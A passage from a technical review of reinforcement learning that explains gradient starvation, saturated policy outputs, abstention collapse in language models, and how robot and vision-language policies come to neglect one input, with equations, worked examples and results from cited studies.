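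The effect looks even weaker in the individual runs. Two of the four escapes still began the career at maximum effort and counted as escapes only because their later schedules differed. Only two runs kept a low starting effort and came close to the best result or exceeded it, so eight of ten still saturated at the start, as before. The reward helps explain this because it is proportional to effort^0.6, which rises almost twice as steeply at an effort of 0.2 as at full effort. Starting low therefore does little to weaken the early push toward higher effort.

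The warning signal had no detectable effect in a test that used PPO in the ordinary simulator rather than the runs with a fixed division of work. Careers ended 0.65 years earlier in the 20 runs with the signal than in the 20 runs with zeros in its place, a difference within the variation between runs. The signal is informative only above a damage level of 0.3, and the PPO careers ended at 0.16. They also ended for lack of block-laying, which the signal does not measure. The test therefore cannot show whether a saturated output would block a useful warning.

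The study has other limits. Maass and Janzen did not measure gradient sizes, so the evidence that saturation kept the policies from changing is indirect. The effort head still responded to at least one input, because effort fell with age. The effort head and the share head have a common trunk, so training one can alter the other. A second simulation, of a basketball career, produced the same pattern in four of ten runs, but it is not an independent replication because it uses the same engine as the first.

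### Rewards that fall to zero

Every effort level earns something in the bricklayer's career, but the gradient can disappear more completely when a whole range of actions earns exactly zero. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained a policy to bid in five auctions in a row against an opponent that always bids 5. A bid below 5 loses and costs nothing, while a bid above 5 wins and the policy pays what it bid. At the end, the policy receives a payment for what it has won. The best bid is therefore just above 5, next to the range of losing bids.

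An update that lowers the bids slightly too far can leave the policy with no wins to learn from. For example, if bids vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.5, a policy that bids 4 on average still wins 2.3 percent of auctions, or about six of the 250 in each round of training. A policy that bids 3 on average wins about one auction every 125 rounds. When every bid in a round loses, basic REINFORCE makes no update.

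Kumar and colleagues started the average bid at 10, well inside the winning region. They used three random starts for each of three step sizes, so each cell in this table covers nine runs. The cell shows how many of those runs had a reward that reached at least 5 and then fell to nearly zero.

| Treatment | REINFORCE | REINFORCE with a baseline | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed step size, ReLU output | 5 | 5 | 6 |
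| Fixed step size, softplus output | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normalised step, ReLU output | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Normalised step, softplus output | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A ReLU output equals max(0, z), so its slope is zero whenever z is negative. Softplus, log(1 + e^z), is a smooth version whose slope shrinks but never reaches zero. The normalised step divides each update by the size of the gradient, which prevents a single large jump into the losing region. It also scales up small gradients, so a round with one winning bid can still move the policy a useful distance.

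The treatments can't be ranked by these counts, because step size and training length differ between rows. A run that did not collapse may also have learned nothing. Five of the nine actor-critic runs with a fixed step and a softplus output never reached a useful reward. In a longer comparison with larger steps, all six actor-critic runs of that type collapsed.

The actor-critic results have a further cause. This method trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and uses the predictions to calculate advantages. Kumar and colleagues examined the critic shortly before one collapse. A bid just above 5 was worth about 15 and a bid below it about 10, but the critic's predictions implied about −5 and 0 respectively. The advantages therefore favoured losing bids, and a smaller step would only have slowed the policy's move toward them. This diagnosis comes from one checkpoint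 in one run, so it may not explain the other collapses.

The network's initial weights also made the policy's responses fragile. Kumar and colleagues set the output weights to zero, so the first bids did not depend on the state of the auction, and the earlier layers received no gradient in the first update. They did not measure how strongly later bids responded to the state.

### When the KL penalty fades with the reward

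The KL penalty pulls a model back toward its starting version during training. In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) showed why this pull can fail to reverse a collapse in language models that may decline to answer.

A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ, and declining earns 0. Answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 82 percent for λ = 4.5. The model answers with probability σ(v), where v is the score of a gate that decides between answering and declining. If v₀ is the starting value, the gradient of the KL penalty is

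∂KL/∂v = σ′(v)·(v − v₀)

The distance v − v₀ grows as the model moves away from v₀, but the slope σ′(v) shrinks much faster. With v₀ = 2, the model initially answers 88 percent of questions. At v = 0, the penalty's gradient has magnitude 0.5. At v = −10, the distance is six times as large, but the gradient is about 900 times smaller. The reward gradient also contains the factor σ′(v), so both gradients shrink together.

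The total KL penalty is also small. Moving from 88 percent answers to none adds 2.1 units of KL, or a penalty of 0.02 points per question at a typical penalty strength of 0.01. In one of Che and colleagues' simulations, the model knows half the questions well (90 percent correct) and half poorly (20 percent). With λ = 4.5, answering all of them loses about 1.5 points per question on average, so the reward gained by not answering easily outweighs the KL penalty.

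Collapse in their analysis requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- Declining is an action that the policy samples during training.
- Questions share a bounded readout, a small set of parameters that turns a confidence signal of limited range into the decision for every question.

The third condition causes the harm to questions the model can answer. Losses on hard questions lower a shared bias, which makes the model less likely to answer the easy ones too. If each question had its own parameter, a weak penalty would let each parameter settle close to the right decision.

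A simplified calculation reproduces the rate of collapse. Let D be the average loss per answer. When answers are rare, their probability is about e^v, and the gradient lowers v at the rate D·e^v. Solving this equation gives a probability of about 1/(D·t) after time t. The average reward is −D times that probability, or about −1/t. The full proof gives the same rate up to logarithmic factors, over a limited period of training. The reward curve would climb steadily toward zero while the model stops answering.

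GRPO changes both the rate and the effective penalty because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in its group. If a group of G attempts contains one answer and G − 1 refusals, that answer's advantage is +√(G − 1) when it is right and −√(G − 1) when it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. The effective penalty is then 1, which lowers the threshold for answering from 82 percent to 50 percent in the example.

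Che and colleagues tested the mechanism on short factual questions with two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. They used RLOO, an algorithm that subtracts the average reward of the other attempts from each attempt's reward, without dividing by the spread. The model's first token determined whether it would answer.

In all three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the model's median probability of answering across 500 easier questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates. By update 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000 in all three runs, which is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the collapse on the easier ones.

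At the end of training, the measured reward gradient was exactly zero and the penalty's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control, the reward gradient was 108. The exact zero is probably due to sampling as well as saturation, because when the model declines every question in a batch, every reward is the same.

The single run with the 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates, then stayed near a probability of 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 updates. It escaped between updates 6,300 and 7,900, and the median returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65. The collapsed state in this run was therefore a plateau rather than an attractor. The smaller model did not escape within 8,000 updates.

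### Repairs that keep a gradient

Che and colleagues' repair removes declining from the actions available in training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c, and a threshold on c decides afterwards which answers to show. With Y = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

α·Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

If the model is right with probability q, the gradient on c is 2(q − c). This gradient has no factor that vanishes when the model is certain, so a confidence of zero still moves toward q. The weight α has to exceed 1. Without the α term, a model that is right 30 percent of the time and reports 30 percent confidence could raise its reward by becoming less accurate, because being certain of failure scores better than being uncertain.

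With α = 2, the smaller model answered 78 to 81 percent of questions, up from 47 percent, and its accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent. In one run, the larger model answered 98 percent of questions and reached 94 percent accuracy. These tests took the model's confidence from a linear readout of its internal state. It is not yet known whether the repair works when the model states its confidence in words, or what effects it has outside short factual questions.

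Another repair keeps the gate but changes the objective so that the gradient does not vanish. One option is to reverse the KL penalty, so that it measures the divergence of the starting policy from the current one. The penalty's gradient on v is then σ(v) − σ(v₀), which stays near −0.88 in the example however far v falls. With a loss of 1.5 points per answer, a reversed penalty of strength 0.01 would keep the model answering about 0.6 percent of questions. Those answers provide some evidence for learning, but the penalty alone does not train the model to choose which questions to answer.

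Arora and colleagues instead maximise

(1 − c)·log p_S + c·log(1 − p_E)

The gradient of p_S is p_S·g_S, but taking the logarithm removes the small factor p_S and leaves g_S. For a policy with three direct scores, c = 0.4, and probabilities of 0.999 for fallback and 0.0005 each for success and error, the ordinary gradient has a size of about 0.0004, and the gradient with the logarithm has a size of about 0.85. In a larger network, the gradient still vanishes if g_S does, but the proof assumes that g_S does not vanish.

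The proof also assumes exact gradients. In practice, the algorithm divides each success's weight by the number of successes in its group, so it has nothing to amplify in a group without successes. When the probability of success is 0.0005, more than 99 percent of groups of 16 attempts contain no success, so the objective is most useful before the policy becomes that certain.

The experiments suggest that it often acts in time. In a maze with a difficult goal and an easily reached safe square, policies trained with GRPO and RLOO went to the safe square in every attempt after a few updates when its reward was 0.4. RLOO policies did the same at every tested reward of 0.3 or more, but almost never at 0.1. Entropy bonuses did not help, which is consistent with Che and colleagues' proof that the gradient of an entropy bonus also vanishes at saturation. Over three random starts, the new objective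 produced more successes and fewer errors than the alternatives tested.

The new objective also prevented collapse in language models. With RLOO, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to decline every mathematics problem in its training set. With the new objective, it solved 21 percent and declined 58 percent. In the puzzle game Minesweeper, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with RLOO neither won nor hit a mine, because it always took the safe fallback. With the new objective and c = 0.5, it won 77.4 percent of games and hit a mine in 6.0 percent. When trained without a reward for the fallback, it won 67.4 percent and hit a mine in 17.0 percent.

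### Units that stop responding inside the network

The same loss of slope can occur in the hidden layers. If a ReLU unit outputs zero for every input the agent meets, its incoming weights get no gradient, and researchers call the unit inactive, dead or dormant. Such units are one cause of *loss of plasticity*, the decline in a network's ability to learn new targets as training continues.

*No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) documents an extreme case in PPO. Performance collapsed in three of six Atari games and three of four simulated robot tasks. In the collapsed networks that were analysed, the units in the last hidden layer were inactive, so only the constant bias determined the output, and the policy gave the same nearly uniform action probabilities in every state. Its entropy was therefore high, unlike that of a policy with a saturated output.

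PPO's clipping did not prevent this. Clipping is meant to limit how far an update changes the action probabilities in each sampled state. But when few units remain active, different states look almost the same to the output layer, so an update for one state also changes the others. The networks also became worse at fitting new targets, which made recovery unlikely. Moalla and colleagues added a penalty on changes in the units' inputs between one version of the policy and the next. They penalised inputs rather than outputs because an inactive ReLU unit passes no gradient back from its output. The penalty prevented the collapse in two Atari games.

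Later work has focused on restoring the size of the gradient. Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that deeper networks had smaller gradients, more inactive units and lower scores. The gradient of an early layer is a product of one factor for each later layer, so several small factors can make it vanish. Creus Castanyer and colleagues connected the image features directly to every later layer, which shortens that product, and used an optimiser that adjusts its steps to the curvature of the objective.

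Together the two changes improved PQN, an algorithm that learns action values, in 90 percent of 57 Atari games, with a median gain of 83 percent. They improved PPO in 84 percent of the games, with a median gain of 31 percent. These results are for whole networks, and higher scores do not show that a policy has started using an input it previously ignored.

*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a way the gradient can shrink without any units becoming inactive. Many algorithms store past experience and train on random samples of it. After k episodes, the newest one makes up 1/k of the data. If the network has already minimised its error on the older data, those data contribute no gradient, and the gradient from the new episode is divided by k. This calculation leaves out changes in the learning targets, which can add a gradient of their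 own. If the store has a fixed capacity, the share of new data also stops falling once the store is full.

Their remedy samples recent experience more often, with a weight that falls linearly with age to a set minimum. It improved three algorithms on simulated control tasks and Atari games. They tracked plasticity with GraMa, a 2025 measure based on the size of each unit's gradients instead of its outputs. Changing the sampling weights cannot revive a ReLU unit that is inactive on all the stored data, because every sample still gives it a gradient of zero.

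Of these methods, extra connections between layers do not help a saturated output, because the gradient is multiplied by the output's small slope before it reaches them. An optimiser that adjusts for curvature could in principle cancel the slope. For a gate that answers with probability σ(v), the relevant measure of curvature is σ′(v), and dividing the reward gradient by it removes that factor. With sampled actions, though, the same correction can make a policy commit to whichever action it happens to try first, as the natural policy gradient does.

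## Competition between inputs that predict the same reward

Gradient starvation can block learning from a single input while the rest of the network learns normally, because the policy already earns most of the reward through a *competing pathway* that carries another input. A saturated output or an inactive layer instead blocks learning from every input that passes through it.

Suppose a warehouse robot can identify the right parcel by its label or by the colour of its box, and the colour is right nine times in ten. Colour is much easier to learn. Once the robot relies on colour, reading the label would improve its choice for only one parcel in ten.

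### The theory of gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved a limit for a simple case of this kind. Every example of one class contains feature 1, a fraction f of them also contains feature 2, and neither feature occurs in the other class. Training stops when the network's confidence is at least 1 − δ on every example of the class. If the network then sees feature 2 alone, its confidence is at most

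1 / (1 + e^(−f·log((1−δ)/δ)))

With f = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, the network is at least 99.99 percent confident on its training examples but at most 72 percent confident on feature 2 alone, even though feature 2 identifies the class perfectly.

The proof compares how fast the network learns the two features. Let a and b be the learned strengths of features 1 and 2, and k the output weight. Then

db/dt = f·k / (1 + e^(k(a+b)))

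da/dt = db/dt + (1 − f)·k / (1 + e^(ka))

So a grows at least 1/f times as fast as b. Part of this gap would exist without competition, since a rare feature is learned slowly even on its own. The starvation comes from the a in the denominator of the first equation. As a grows, the gradient for b shrinks on the examples that contain both features.

They also trained a network to tell cats from dogs after brightening every dog photo and darkening every cat photo. The network classified altered test photos perfectly but got only 43.2 percent of the original photos right, which is worse than guessing.

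Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned the idea into a general definition. They studied very wide networks, whose outputs are almost linear in the weights during training. In such a network, a *feature* is a direction in which the weights can move, and its *strength* s measures how much the outputs change when they do. The network's *response* r to a feature measures how much its outputs currently depend on that feature. Feature i starves feature j if

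d r_j* / d(s_i²) < 0

where r_j* is the response to j at the end of training. In other words, if feature i were stronger, the network would end up responding less to feature j.

Features can affect each other in this way only if they are *coupled*, meaning that they occur in the same examples. The main theorem covers two features of unequal strength, where each example consists mostly of one feature and a small amount of the other. The stronger feature then always starves the weaker one. To see why, let αᵢ be the error that remains on example i, uᵢ the amount of feature 2 in that example, and λ the strength of *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. At the end of training,

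r₂* = (s₂²/λ) · Σᵢ uᵢαᵢ

The response to feature 2 is therefore a sum of leftover errors. A stronger feature 1 reduces those errors, so the response to feature 2 is weaker.

The theorem assumes two classes, a nearly linear network, weak coupling and the *cross-entropy* loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct answer. In a small experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues trained an ordinary network to separate two curved clusters of points. No straight line could separate the clusters, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After they shifted the clusters slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only one coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not change this result.

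Their remedy, *spectral decoupling*, penalises large outputs instead of large weights. Let mᵢ be the *margin* of example i, which is the network's output score multiplied by +1 or −1 so that it is positive when the answer is right. The loss becomes

Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) + (λ/2)·Σᵢ mᵢ²

With this penalty, the equation for each example's error no longer includes the other examples' errors, so learning a strong feature cannot remove the training signal for a weak one.

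Pezeshki and colleagues tested the spectral decoupling penalty on images of digits whose colour matched the correct class 80 to 90 percent of the time in training but only 10 percent of the time in the test. Accuracy was 23.7 percent with ordinary training, 68.4 percent with the penalty, and 73.0 percent for a network trained on grey images. The penalised network still learned the colour, but it also learned the shapes and was less certain about colour alone. They tuned every method on the test conditions, so the penalty may work less well when such data is unavailable.

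### What later work corrected

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found a simple case that the 2020 theory does not cover. Their linear classifier receives one feature that always gives the right answer, a *shortcut* that is right 90 percent of the time but ten times larger, and 298 random noise features. After 50,000 passes through 1,000 examples, the training loss was about 10⁻⁹. When they reversed the relation between the shortcut and the answer, the classifier got less than 40 percent right.

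The classifier made almost no training errors, even on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, because it had memorised those exceptions from their noise. Puli and colleagues explain that when a linear classifier can separate the data, gradient descent moves toward the smallest weights that keep every example's margin above a fixed level. Because the shortcut is large, it needs only a small weight, and a small contribution from the noise is enough to classify the exceptions correctly. They proved that gradient descent can favour this combination over the reliable feature even when the classifier has fewer weights than examples.

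Spectral decoupling still works in this case, even though the case violates an assumption of the 2020 analysis. Puli and colleagues attribute this to *uniform margins*. If the network gives weight a to the shortcut and b to the reliable feature, the margin is b + a when the two agree and b − a when they disagree. The penalised loss is lowest at one margin, and all examples can share that margin only if a is zero. Other losses that encourage equal margins worked about as well.

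Puli and colleagues also found a smaller benefit from spectral decoupling than Pezeshki and colleagues had. On a data set of celebrity photos in which few blond people are men, Pezeshki and colleagues reported that the method raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40 to 83 percent. With carefully tuned learning rate and weight decay, Puli and colleagues got 73 percent from ordinary training and 81 percent from spectral decoupling.

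A network may also lose a useful feature after encoding it. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that image classifiers encode the misleading feature in some layers and progressively discard the useful ones in later layers. A useful feature may therefore be present in an early layer even when the network's output ignores it.

### The same two inputs under labels and rewards

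All of this theory concerns classifiers trained on labelled answers. A policy trained on rewards can starve an input much more severely, as an extension of the earlier one-input example shows.

Let x be +1 or −1 equally often, and let the right action match x. A second input, y, agrees with x in 90 percent of cases. The policy chooses action +1 with probability σ(z), where

z = U·y + v·w·x

The easy input y has a direct weight, U, while x passes through two small weights, v and w, whose product is c. The cases are balanced, so no bias term is needed.

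With labels, training maximises the average log-probability of the right action. With rewards of 1 and 0, it maximises the average probability of that action. While c is still close to zero, the gradients on c are

labels: 0.9·σ(−U) + 0.1·σ(U)

rewards: σ′(U) = σ(U)·σ(−U)

At U = 5 the policy follows y with a probability of 99.3 percent, and each kind of case contributes as follows.

| Case | Share of cases | Gradient per case, labels | Gradient per case, rewards |
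|---|---|---|---|
| y agrees with x | 90% | 0.0067 | 0.0066 |
| y disagrees with x | 10% | 0.9933 | 0.0066 |
| Average | | 0.105 | 0.0066 |

The gradient left for x is 16 times larger with labels than with rewards. Nearly all of the difference comes from the cases in which y is misleading, where the policy gives the right action a probability of only 0.7 percent. In these cases a label produces a gradient close to its maximum, but a reward does so only when the policy happens to take the right action, as in the one-input example.

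U also changes differently under the two objectives. With labels, its gradient is 0.9·σ(−U) − 0.1·σ(U), which reaches zero when e^U = 9, or U ≈ 2.2. At that point the policy follows y 90 percent of the time, matching how often y is right, and the gradient for x is still 0.18. With rewards, the gradient on U is 0.8·σ′(U), which is always positive because following y more often increases the expected reward as long as x contributes nothing. U therefore keeps growing and the gradient for x keeps shrinking.

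In both cases x eventually wins under exact gradients. A numerical solution, with U starting at zero and v and w equal, gives these approximate values:

| | Labels, v = w = 0.01 | Rewards, v = w = 0.01 | Labels, v = w = 0.0001 | Rewards, v = w = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest U | 1.8 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| Lowest probability of the right action when y misleads | 16% | 5.5% | 11% | 0.15% |
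| Time when x outweighs y | 21 | 94 | 46 | 3,100 |

With a learning rate of 0.01, the last row corresponds to 4,600 steps with labels and 310,000 with rewards for the smaller starting weights. Near the worst point of the slowest run, with batches of 64, only about one batch in 107 would contain a right action in a misleading case. A real training run could easily end before x had any effect.

Labels have an advantage only because y sometimes disagrees with x. If the two always agreed, the gradients at U = 5 would be 0.0067 and 0.0066, and x would starve under both objectives.

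*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) measured this effect of exceptions in networks trained on labels. At an imbalance setting of 0.9, examples that contradicted a shortcut produced 9 to 17 times as much gradient as examples that fitted it, because the network already classified the fitting examples with high confidence. The extra gradient can help the network learn the general rule, although one-layer models kept relying on the shortcut at settings of 0.7 or more. In the two-input example, the corresponding ratio per case is e^U when training on labels, or 9 when U settles at 2.2. When training on rewards, the ratio is 1 at every value of U, so exceptions don't give a policy this extra help.

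### Robot arms that neglect the camera

Robots often receive two inputs that predict the same movement, camera images and *proprioception* (readings of the robot's own position). Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, studied policies that combine them. The policies learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, so the main results do not involve rewards.

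Adding the readings lowered the average success rate over eight simulated tasks from 73 percent with images alone to 63 percent. The readings change clearly as the arm moves, whereas the image may change by only a few pixels, so the policy can reduce its training error faster by using the readings. But the readings don't include the target object's position, which varied between tests.

To find out when vision mattered, Lu and colleagues let the image-only policy assemble two parts but handed control to the combined policy for ten time steps. The swap made little difference while the arm was moving steadily. Success fell noticeably when the swap came at a change of movement, when the policy has to see where the object is, for example to locate the base or fit the parts together.

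In a second test, Lu and colleagues froze the combined policy's visual pathway and trained a new output on it. The resulting policy succeeded in 61 percent of assembly attempts, compared with 83 percent for the policy trained on images alone. The combined policy's visual pathway had therefore learned less, so the fault was not only in how the policy weighed its two inputs.

Their remedy slows the learning of the readings' pathway around changes of movement. An algorithm divides each demonstration into stretches of steady motion, and a small network then estimates the probability ρ that a given moment is a transition. During the first half of training, the step for the weights that process the readings becomes

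λ·(1 − ρ) × the ordinary step, with λ = 0.3

| | Images only | Both inputs | Both inputs, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated tasks, average success | 73% | 63% | 81% |
| Six tasks on real robots, successes in 120 trials | 76 | 52 | 99 |
| Assembly with objects in new positions | 78% | 62% | 88% |
| New output on the frozen visual pathway, assembly | – | 61% | 74% |

The improvement in the last row is the most direct evidence that the adjustment helped the starved pathway. The timing also seems to matter, because transitions marked by human annotators gave smaller gains on seven of the eight simulated tasks. However, the algorithm averages ρ over a batch, so part of the benefit may come simply from slowing the readings' pathway. The role of λ is also unclear, because Lu and colleagues describe small values as too weak a correction, but in their formula a smaller λ makes the step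 smaller.

A short experiment applied the adjustment to policies that kept learning from their own experience after imitation. In a bin-picking task, success was 71 percent with images alone, 50 percent with both inputs and 82 percent with the adjustment. The three conditions ranked the same way in two other tasks. These results suggest that the competition persists when the robot collects its own data, but the policies had already learned to neglect vision during imitation.

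### Robots that ignore instructions

*Vision-language-action models* are robot policies that receive camera images and a written instruction. Most learn from demonstrations, and in many demonstration datasets each scene appears with only one task. If scenes with a cabinet always come with the instruction "open the cabinet", the policy can infer the instruction from the image.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained one such model with its instructions hidden and compared it with a version that received them.

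| Test | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In LIBERO Goal the same scene goes with several tasks, so the image does not reveal what to do. In the other tests it usually does. The information that the action A can carry about the instruction L, once the image V is known, has an upper limit:

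I(L; A | V) ≤ H(L | V)

If the image determines the instruction, the right side is zero, so the left is too. *APT* (2026) uses this limit to show that a policy that sees only the image can come within H(L | V) of the best possible training loss. The paper also argues that gradient descent prefers the image-only policy because it is simpler. That is plausible but does not follow from the limit, which shows only that a policy gains little from reading the instruction.

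The results of Lian and colleagues show that these tests often do not require language, but not that a model trained with instructions ignores them. The 97.4 percent score on LIBERO Goal shows that such a model can use instructions when the task requires them. Changing the instruction while keeping the scene the same tests whether a model ignores its instructions. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) did this with several published models and found that they tended to carry out the task they had been trained on in that scene.

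*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) ran a similar test on six models and recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA went to the location for the scene's original task in every episode, and SmolVLA did so in 167 of 200. Three related models, π₀, π₀-FAST and π₀.₅, responded to the new instruction by going to where the requested object had been during training, in 197, 191 and 157 of 200 episodes respectively.

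A second test swapped the requested object with another one. The five models other than π₀.₅ closed the gripper where the object had been in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object itself. π₀.₅ reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. The π₀ models had thus learned to use the object's name instead of looking for it, while the first three used the scene instead of the instruction. Which input a policy neglects depends on the model as well as the data.

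*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) blocked the flow of information between parts of each network and found that visual features pull the planned action toward the familiar task in early layers. Later layers bring the action back in line with the instruction in some models but not in others.

### Vision-language models that learn without looking

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), an overview, concludes that models that answer questions about images tend to neglect the image, while models that choose actions neglect the instruction. In question answering, the text alone often narrows down the answer.

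Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, tested whether reinforcement learning teaches such models to use images. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on geometry questions, with either the real image, no image or a plain grey one, and tested every version with real images. Training with real images raised accuracy by 0.238, from a baseline of 0.175. Training without images raised it by 0.137 and training with grey images by 0.125, so more than half of the gain required no visual information during training. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training with grey images gave 78 percent of the gain from training with real ones.

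The trained models still used images. The model trained on real images scored 0.41 with an image at test time, but only about 0.10 without one. Reinforcement learning had mostly improved how the model used visual information it could already extract.

In a further experiment, Ye and colleagues deliberately added a competing pathway. They drew scenes of labelled points and asked questions such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" The question did not name the point, so the model had to find it in the image. Over 30 training steps with images alone, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on new, denser scenes rose by 0.323. It rose by only 0.120 when each training image came with a text description that contained the answer. The images, the reward and the number of steps were the same, and by the end both versions answered almost all training questions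 correctly. With grey images in training, the model learned essentially nothing about finding points.

This is the clearest evidence in reinforcement learning that an easier input can hold back the learning of a harder one. Ye and colleagues did not measure gradients, so the mechanism is an inference, but zero-advantage groups are an obvious candidate. With five attempts at each question and 98 percent accuracy, only about one group in ten would contain both right and wrong answers if all questions were equally hard.

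Learning can continue after the training reward is nearly perfect. With images alone, the reward exceeded 0.97 by step 13, but accuracy on new scenes kept rising until step 75. The remaining errors could still train the model to use the images because it had no other way to answer.

Longer training can damage visual skills. In two 400-step runs on the geometry questions, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 0.175 to about 0.44, while its score for locating named points fell from 0.455 to about 0.41, even though every question came with its real image.

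In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report stronger neglect of images. When they removed the images from several benchmarks, a model trained with GRPO lost almost no accuracy, and one trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, gained 3.5 percent on a mathematics benchmark. They conclude that the models had become blind reasoners. The choice of benchmark probably explains much of the difference from the geometry results, because many such tests are multiple-choice and a model can score well by guessing. Ye and colleagues found that, without images, an untrained model kept 83 percent of its accuracy on one benchmark but only 27 percent of its accuracy above chance.

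The neglect may also begin suddenly. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about videos and regularly tested it with the video frames shuffled. At first, about 76 percent of its answers stayed the same after shuffling. Between training steps 16 and 24, this rose to about 91 percent in both runs.

Xu then subtracted a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer was correct and did not change after shuffling. With λ = 1, the share of unchanged answers first rose to 89 percent and then fell to 67 percent, and with λ = 2 it settled at 48 percent. Fifty steps with the penalty brought the share down to 60 percent when they came before the sudden rise, but left it between 78 and 88 percent when they came well after.

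Two features of this design make the results harder to interpret. Shuffling leaves every frame intact, so the model should give the same answer after shuffling whenever a single frame is enough to answer the question. The penalty also makes some correct answers score lower than wrong ones. With λ = 1, a correct answer that stays the same after shuffling earns 0, while a wrong answer in the required format earns 0.1. Accuracy fell from 82 percent without the penalty to 61 percent with λ = 1 and 55 percent with λ = 2. Xu attributes the fall to fewer lucky guesses, but the model may also have learned from the penalty to answer some questions wrongly.

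### When an agent's own habits create the substitute

In the cases so far, the data set determined how often two inputs agreed. A reinforcement-learning agent produces its own data, so its behaviour can create a correlation that the environment does not contain. *Bad Habits* (2023) calls this *policy confounding* and describes it formally.

Suppose a delivery robot at the entrance to a long corridor reads an order to turn left or right at the far end. Either lane of the corridor leads to both exits. Early in training, the robot happens to drive in the left lane after orders to turn left and in the right lane after orders to turn right. From then on, it can choose the correct turn based on its lane at the end of the corridor and no longer needs to remember the order. If someone moves the robot to the other lane halfway along, it turns the wrong way.

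In terms of the two-input example, x is the remembered order and y is the lane. Their agreement was fixed at 90 percent in that example, but here it rises as the robot explores less and keeps to its habit more often. The robot then meets fewer of the exceptions from which it could learn to remember the order. If the habit holds on 90 percent of trips, a robot that remembers the order can earn 0.1 more per trip than one that only looks at its lane. If it holds on 99.9 percent of trips, the difference is 0.001.

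Ordinary tests do not reveal the problem, because the agent follows the same habits during the test. *Bad Habits* therefore distinguishes generalisation to a new environment from generalisation to new paths through the same environment, which it calls *out-of-trajectory generalisation*. It cites earlier reports of well-trained agents that performed badly in simulated robot tasks when they started from states their own policies would not have reached. Policy confounding is one possible cause of those failures. Another is that the agents never learned what to do in states they had not visited.

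### When starvation is useful

If a network learned every feature that predicts the answer in its training data, many of those features would be ones that predict it only by chance. Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggest that gradient starvation partly explains why large networks generalise well, because frequent features take up most of the gradient and the network has less opportunity to memorise the peculiarities of single examples. Pezeshki and colleagues agree that starvation can act as a regulariser when the features learned first are enough to predict the answer in the test data.

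In the two-input example, the benefit of starvation would depend on how reliable x is. If x always gives the right action, a policy that follows y alone loses 0.1 per attempt. But if x predicted the right action only in a small training sample and was unrelated to it everywhere else, a policy that had learned x would do worse in use, and starvation would have prevented this.

A policy can do without an input the task requires only as long as the substitute input keeps working. Spectral decoupling adds a penalty that encourages the network to learn neglected features, but it does not distinguish useful features from accidental ones. An engineer who knows which input should determine the action has better options, such as collecting cases in which the two inputs would lead to different actions. Ye and colleagues found that making one third of the training questions impossible to answer without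 the visual input gave more than 80 percent of the visual improvement achieved by making all of them so, and accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall.

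## Updates that push every input toward the same response

In the examples so far, a policy failed to learn a response to an input. Training can also remove a response the policy has already learned. A weak reward gradient cannot do this alone, because a gradient of zero leaves the weights unchanged. Some other part of the update has to shrink the differences between the policy's responses to different inputs.

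Many training objectives include an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, as well as a KL penalty. Their effects on an input can differ. Suppose x is +1 or −1 equally often and the policy chooses action +1 with probability σ(c·x), so that c measures its response to x. Let Δ be the extra reward for the right action, β the weight of the entropy bonus, κ the weight of the KL penalty and c₀ the starting value of c. Gradient flow then gives

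dc/dt = σ′(c)·[Δ − βc − κ(c − c₀)]

and c settles at (Δ + κc₀)/(β + κ). If both actions earn the same, so that Δ = 0, the entropy bonus alone drives c to zero and the response becomes flat. The KL penalty alone returns c to c₀ and preserves the response. With equal weights, half of the original response remains.

When Δ is 1 and β is 0.001, the entropy bonus has almost no effect, because c approaches 1,000. The bonus erases a response only where reward differences are small. Ignoring x does not reduce the reward where Δ is zero, but the network uses the same weights in other situations where x matters. A real reward difference can also be missing from the attempts that the algorithm samples.

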